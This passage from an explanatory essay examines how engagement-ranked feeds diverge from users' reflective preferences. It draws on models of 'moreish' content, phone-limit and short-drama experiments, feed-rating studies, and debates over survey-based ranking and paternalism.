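| Language lesson | −2 | 8 | −2 + 8/2 = 2 | (−2 + 8)/2 = 3 |

Under the noisy choice rule with α = 1, she picks the celebrity clip 51% of the time, the cooking lesson 31% and the language lesson 19% if she chooses on the spot. If she chooses a day ahead, she picks them 6%, 25% and 69% of the time, respectively. A feed ranked by clicks therefore puts the celebrity clip at the top, and a feed ranked by her advance choices puts it at the bottom. With β = 1, both feeds would start with the language lesson.

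### When longer sessions are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such an app to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. In their model, which leaves out advertising and profit, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can see only what they do.

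In the model, a user looks at one item after another. Her reflective system 2 gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. During each item she also forgoes W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her impulsive system 1 reacts faster. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and his colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. System 2 can close the app only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1, but it also decides whether to open the app, knowing what a visit will be like on average.

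If she opens the app, then

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers the items she sees after she has had enough. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
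| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Much harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, so a platform that tested both changes would see the same improvement. If it kept making its content harder to stop watching, sessions would lengthen until p reached 10/11, when she would see 20 items and get nothing out of them. Just beyond that point she would quit. The model thus explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

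Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since what appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, the value of a visit peaks at 14.7 when p is about 0.68 and she sees 12 items. The longest sessions, of almost 30 items, are again worth nothing to her.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would be enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as directly maximising the value they get.

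A platform could look for several signs of moreishness. It could ask people how long they meant to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably getting harder to stop watching. People who leave as soon as the app suggests a break were probably no longer enjoying it. And if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

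Another test is whether people rate long sessions more highly than short ones. In the model, ratings eventually rise with session length if q is above p and fall if q is below p. But this test would miss the problem in the third row of the table, where q is above p. Longer sessions would get better ratings there, even though the user would gain 4 if the content were easier to leave.

The most doubtful assumption is that system 2 knows what a visit will be like. A naive user of the app in the last row would expect to see 10 items but see 29, lose 9 units of value and come back the next day. The platform would record its longest sessions yet, and nobody would quit. The model also assumes, like the two-system model of donuts and smoothies, that system 2's values are the user's own.

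*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who tries to train her feed by ignoring what tempts her.

In this model, system 2 decides whether a user looks at an item and system 1 decides for how long. Whether she can train the feed to serve her interests depends on how much she values the future, so the people who most need a better feed may be the least able to train one.

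### Limits on phone use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured the conflict between what people choose in advance and what they choose in the moment on their own phones. In the spring and summer of 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a random 60% set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people had to set their limits in advance.

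Although nobody paid them to, 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use, and they kept those limits to the end. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

The researchers also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the following three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The lasting effect suggests that using these apps is partly a habit, in which today's use increases tomorrow's demand. Habit therefore magnifies the effect of temptation. Allcott and his colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would eventually use the apps for 48 minutes (31%) less a day.

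The experiment isolates a conflict between what people want at different times fairly well. Because participants were randomly assigned, the two groups differed only in whether they could set limits. Varying tastes are an unlikely explanation, since they would make people want flexibility, and participants kept their limits for weeks rather than just signing up once.

But the surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use, which may account for some of the effect. The 31% also depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. And the model adds a fixed amount of temptation to each minute of use instead of estimating β, so it can't show whether the same people would be present-biased about anything else.

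People may also overuse their phones because they misjudge how long they spend on them or forget what else they could do with the time. In July 2026, Lee registered *The Price and Quantity of Time in Digital Consumption*, a trial to separate these explanations. Participants receive information about the value of their time, a comparison of their estimated and actual use, both or neither. Misjudged time probably doesn't explain the effect of the limits in the earlier experiment, since people without limits could see the same record of their use.

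Courts have begun to consider such problems. A Brookings brief (2026) cites the 31% estimate and describes a March 2026 decision, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The phone experiment shows that people use these apps more than they plan to, but it doesn't show how much any particular design feature contributes.

### One more episode

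*Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) examines one such feature, the length of a video. It uses data from an American app that sells a drama in 80 one-minute episodes. Viewers buy non-refundable tokens to unlock the episodes, and larger packages cost less per token. Someone who plans to watch the whole series should therefore buy a large package, so a viewer who keeps buying small ones seems to expect to stop soon each time. On this reasoning, paying viewers intended to watch for 28 minutes on average but watched for 51, or 82% more.

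In Bao's explanation, temptation covers only the next few minutes but starts again with every episode. Suppose each minute a woman spends watching wastes 10 cents' worth of her time, but temptation adds 18 cents to the apparent value of each of the next six minutes. One-minute clips then seem worth 8 cents each, so she starts watching, expecting to stop after six. A minute later, the next six look just as good, so she keeps watching. A single 12-minute video would seem worth 6 × 8 − 6 × 10 = −12 cents, so she wouldn't start it.

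Viewers might also buy small packages because they don't yet know whether they like the drama. Bao looks separately at people who buy the smallest packages between episodes 40 and 70, and finds that they still overspend systematically. By that stage, not knowing whether they like the drama is a poor explanation, though the plot could still have the same effect if it becomes more gripping than they expected.

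The estimate of how long temptation lasts is less certain than the estimate of extra viewing. The average length of temptation was 6.6 minutes in the 2025 version, but 11.2 minutes in the updated abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). Extra viewing was 82% in both.

### What people react to and what they want to see

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

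Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site.

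This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people want, but weak evidence of present bias. Participants gave their ratings just after reading, so the study didn't compare an advance choice with an immediate one. Someone who replies angrily to a tweet may want to contradict it without having found it tempting. People may also give answers that make them look better, or rate a tweet more thoughtfully in a survey than they would while scrolling.

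When the researchers re-ranked each person's tweets by these ratings, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) offers some support for this. Young adults arranged their own news feeds, and these resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did. Yet their feeds included a similar amount of news from the other political side, although they said they wanted a range of views.

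### Changing the question or its timing

The simplest remedy is to ask users about what they see. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking a random sample of Facebook users how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests were right about only 48.3% of the videos they identified as interesting. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and its predictions now help to rank videos. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

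These answers are better evidence of interest than viewing time, but people still give them at the time of viewing. The woman in the example could truthfully say that the celebrity clip matches her interests and still wish she had gone to bed.

Platforms can also check whether people come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared several survey questions on a large social media platform. Answers about how likely people were to return for more posts like the one they had seen raised the accuracy of next-day return predictions from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether the video was worth their time left accuracy at 78%. The baseline predictions already used a great deal of data on behaviour, so this doesn't show that return is unrelated to whether people found a video worth their time. But it suggests that a platform could get better at bringing people back without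 learning much about whether their time was well spent.

In a 14-day test, ranking videos partly by predicted answers to the question about returning raised sessions per user by only about 0.03%. "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-term value.

The meaning of a return visit depends on how well the user foresees her own behaviour. The sophisticated user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model opens the app deliberately. A naive user may return because she underestimates how long she will stay, and anyone may return out of habit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that estimates long-term value from users' later actions over a short period. This measure covers more time than a single click, but each later action may also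 be a response to temptation.

Waiting before asking for a rating can help when the user can't yet know the consequences. This matters for AI assistants, which developers often train on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a customer that a laptop will run her design software. She rates the answer highly and discovers the mistake only after buying it. Training on her first rating would reward the false answer. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens after the conversation and showing raters the outcome before they judge the answer. The paper gives a theoretical argument that such hindsight generally makes assistants more useful. The method depends on an accurate simulation, and it corrects false expectations, which are a different problem from present bias.

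Retrospective ratings can also be biased against pleasure. Suppose the app adds a film with an immediate value of 6 and a later value of −1. A day ahead, the woman values it at 2.5 and the cooking lesson at 2, so she prefers the film. The day after, the enjoyment is over. If she then cares only about the present and future, she will rate each option by its later value alone, which is −1 for the film and 3 for the lesson. A feed trained on these ratings would drop a film that she had good reason to choose.

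Advance choices avoid this problem, but people need help expressing them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. When people set up their feeds by hand through a structured form, the figures were 33% and 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may also ask in advance for things they won't enjoy, because they don't picture a distant evening accurately or because their mood changes.

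Learning from the time limits users set doesn't require interviewing them, but a limit shows only that a person wants to spend less time on an app, not which videos she would keep. A default limit would apply to naive users, who wouldn't set their own, while letting others opt out.

### Who gets to overrule a click

Platforms have a reasonable case for using engagement data. Clicks are plentiful, while few people answer surveys. Clicking also takes some of the user's time, whereas people can tell a survey that they love documentaries without watching any. Personalised rankings can also benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which consumers gained substantially more from such rankings than from a uniform list of bestsellers, although some consumers gained much more than others.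 When people use a tool to find a plumber or a spare part, temptation hardly matters and clicks are probably a good guide to what they want.

The objection to overriding users' choices is that it's paternalistic. If a woman keeps choosing celebrity clips, a company that shows her language lessons instead is acting on its own view of what is good for her. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which proposes steering users towards more enriching content, replies that this is merely a choice of which "self" to serve. It argues that users would pick such a system themselves, because it serves the self that makes that choice.

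This is a good reply when users make that choice themselves. When a company makes it for them, the objection stands, because the company has decided both which self counts and which videos are enriching. A platform could instead offer both feeds and let any switch take effect the next day, as with the limits in the phone experiment. Users would then choose between the feeds in advance, and nobody would have to guess which one they preferred.

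Platforms may be reluctant to offer this. Bao simulated three changes to the drama app: removing the smallest token package, setting a default time limit and adding a compulsory break before each purchase. All three made viewers better off by a measure that excludes temptation, but they reduced the platform's profit from $5.38 per user to between $3.88 and $5.13.
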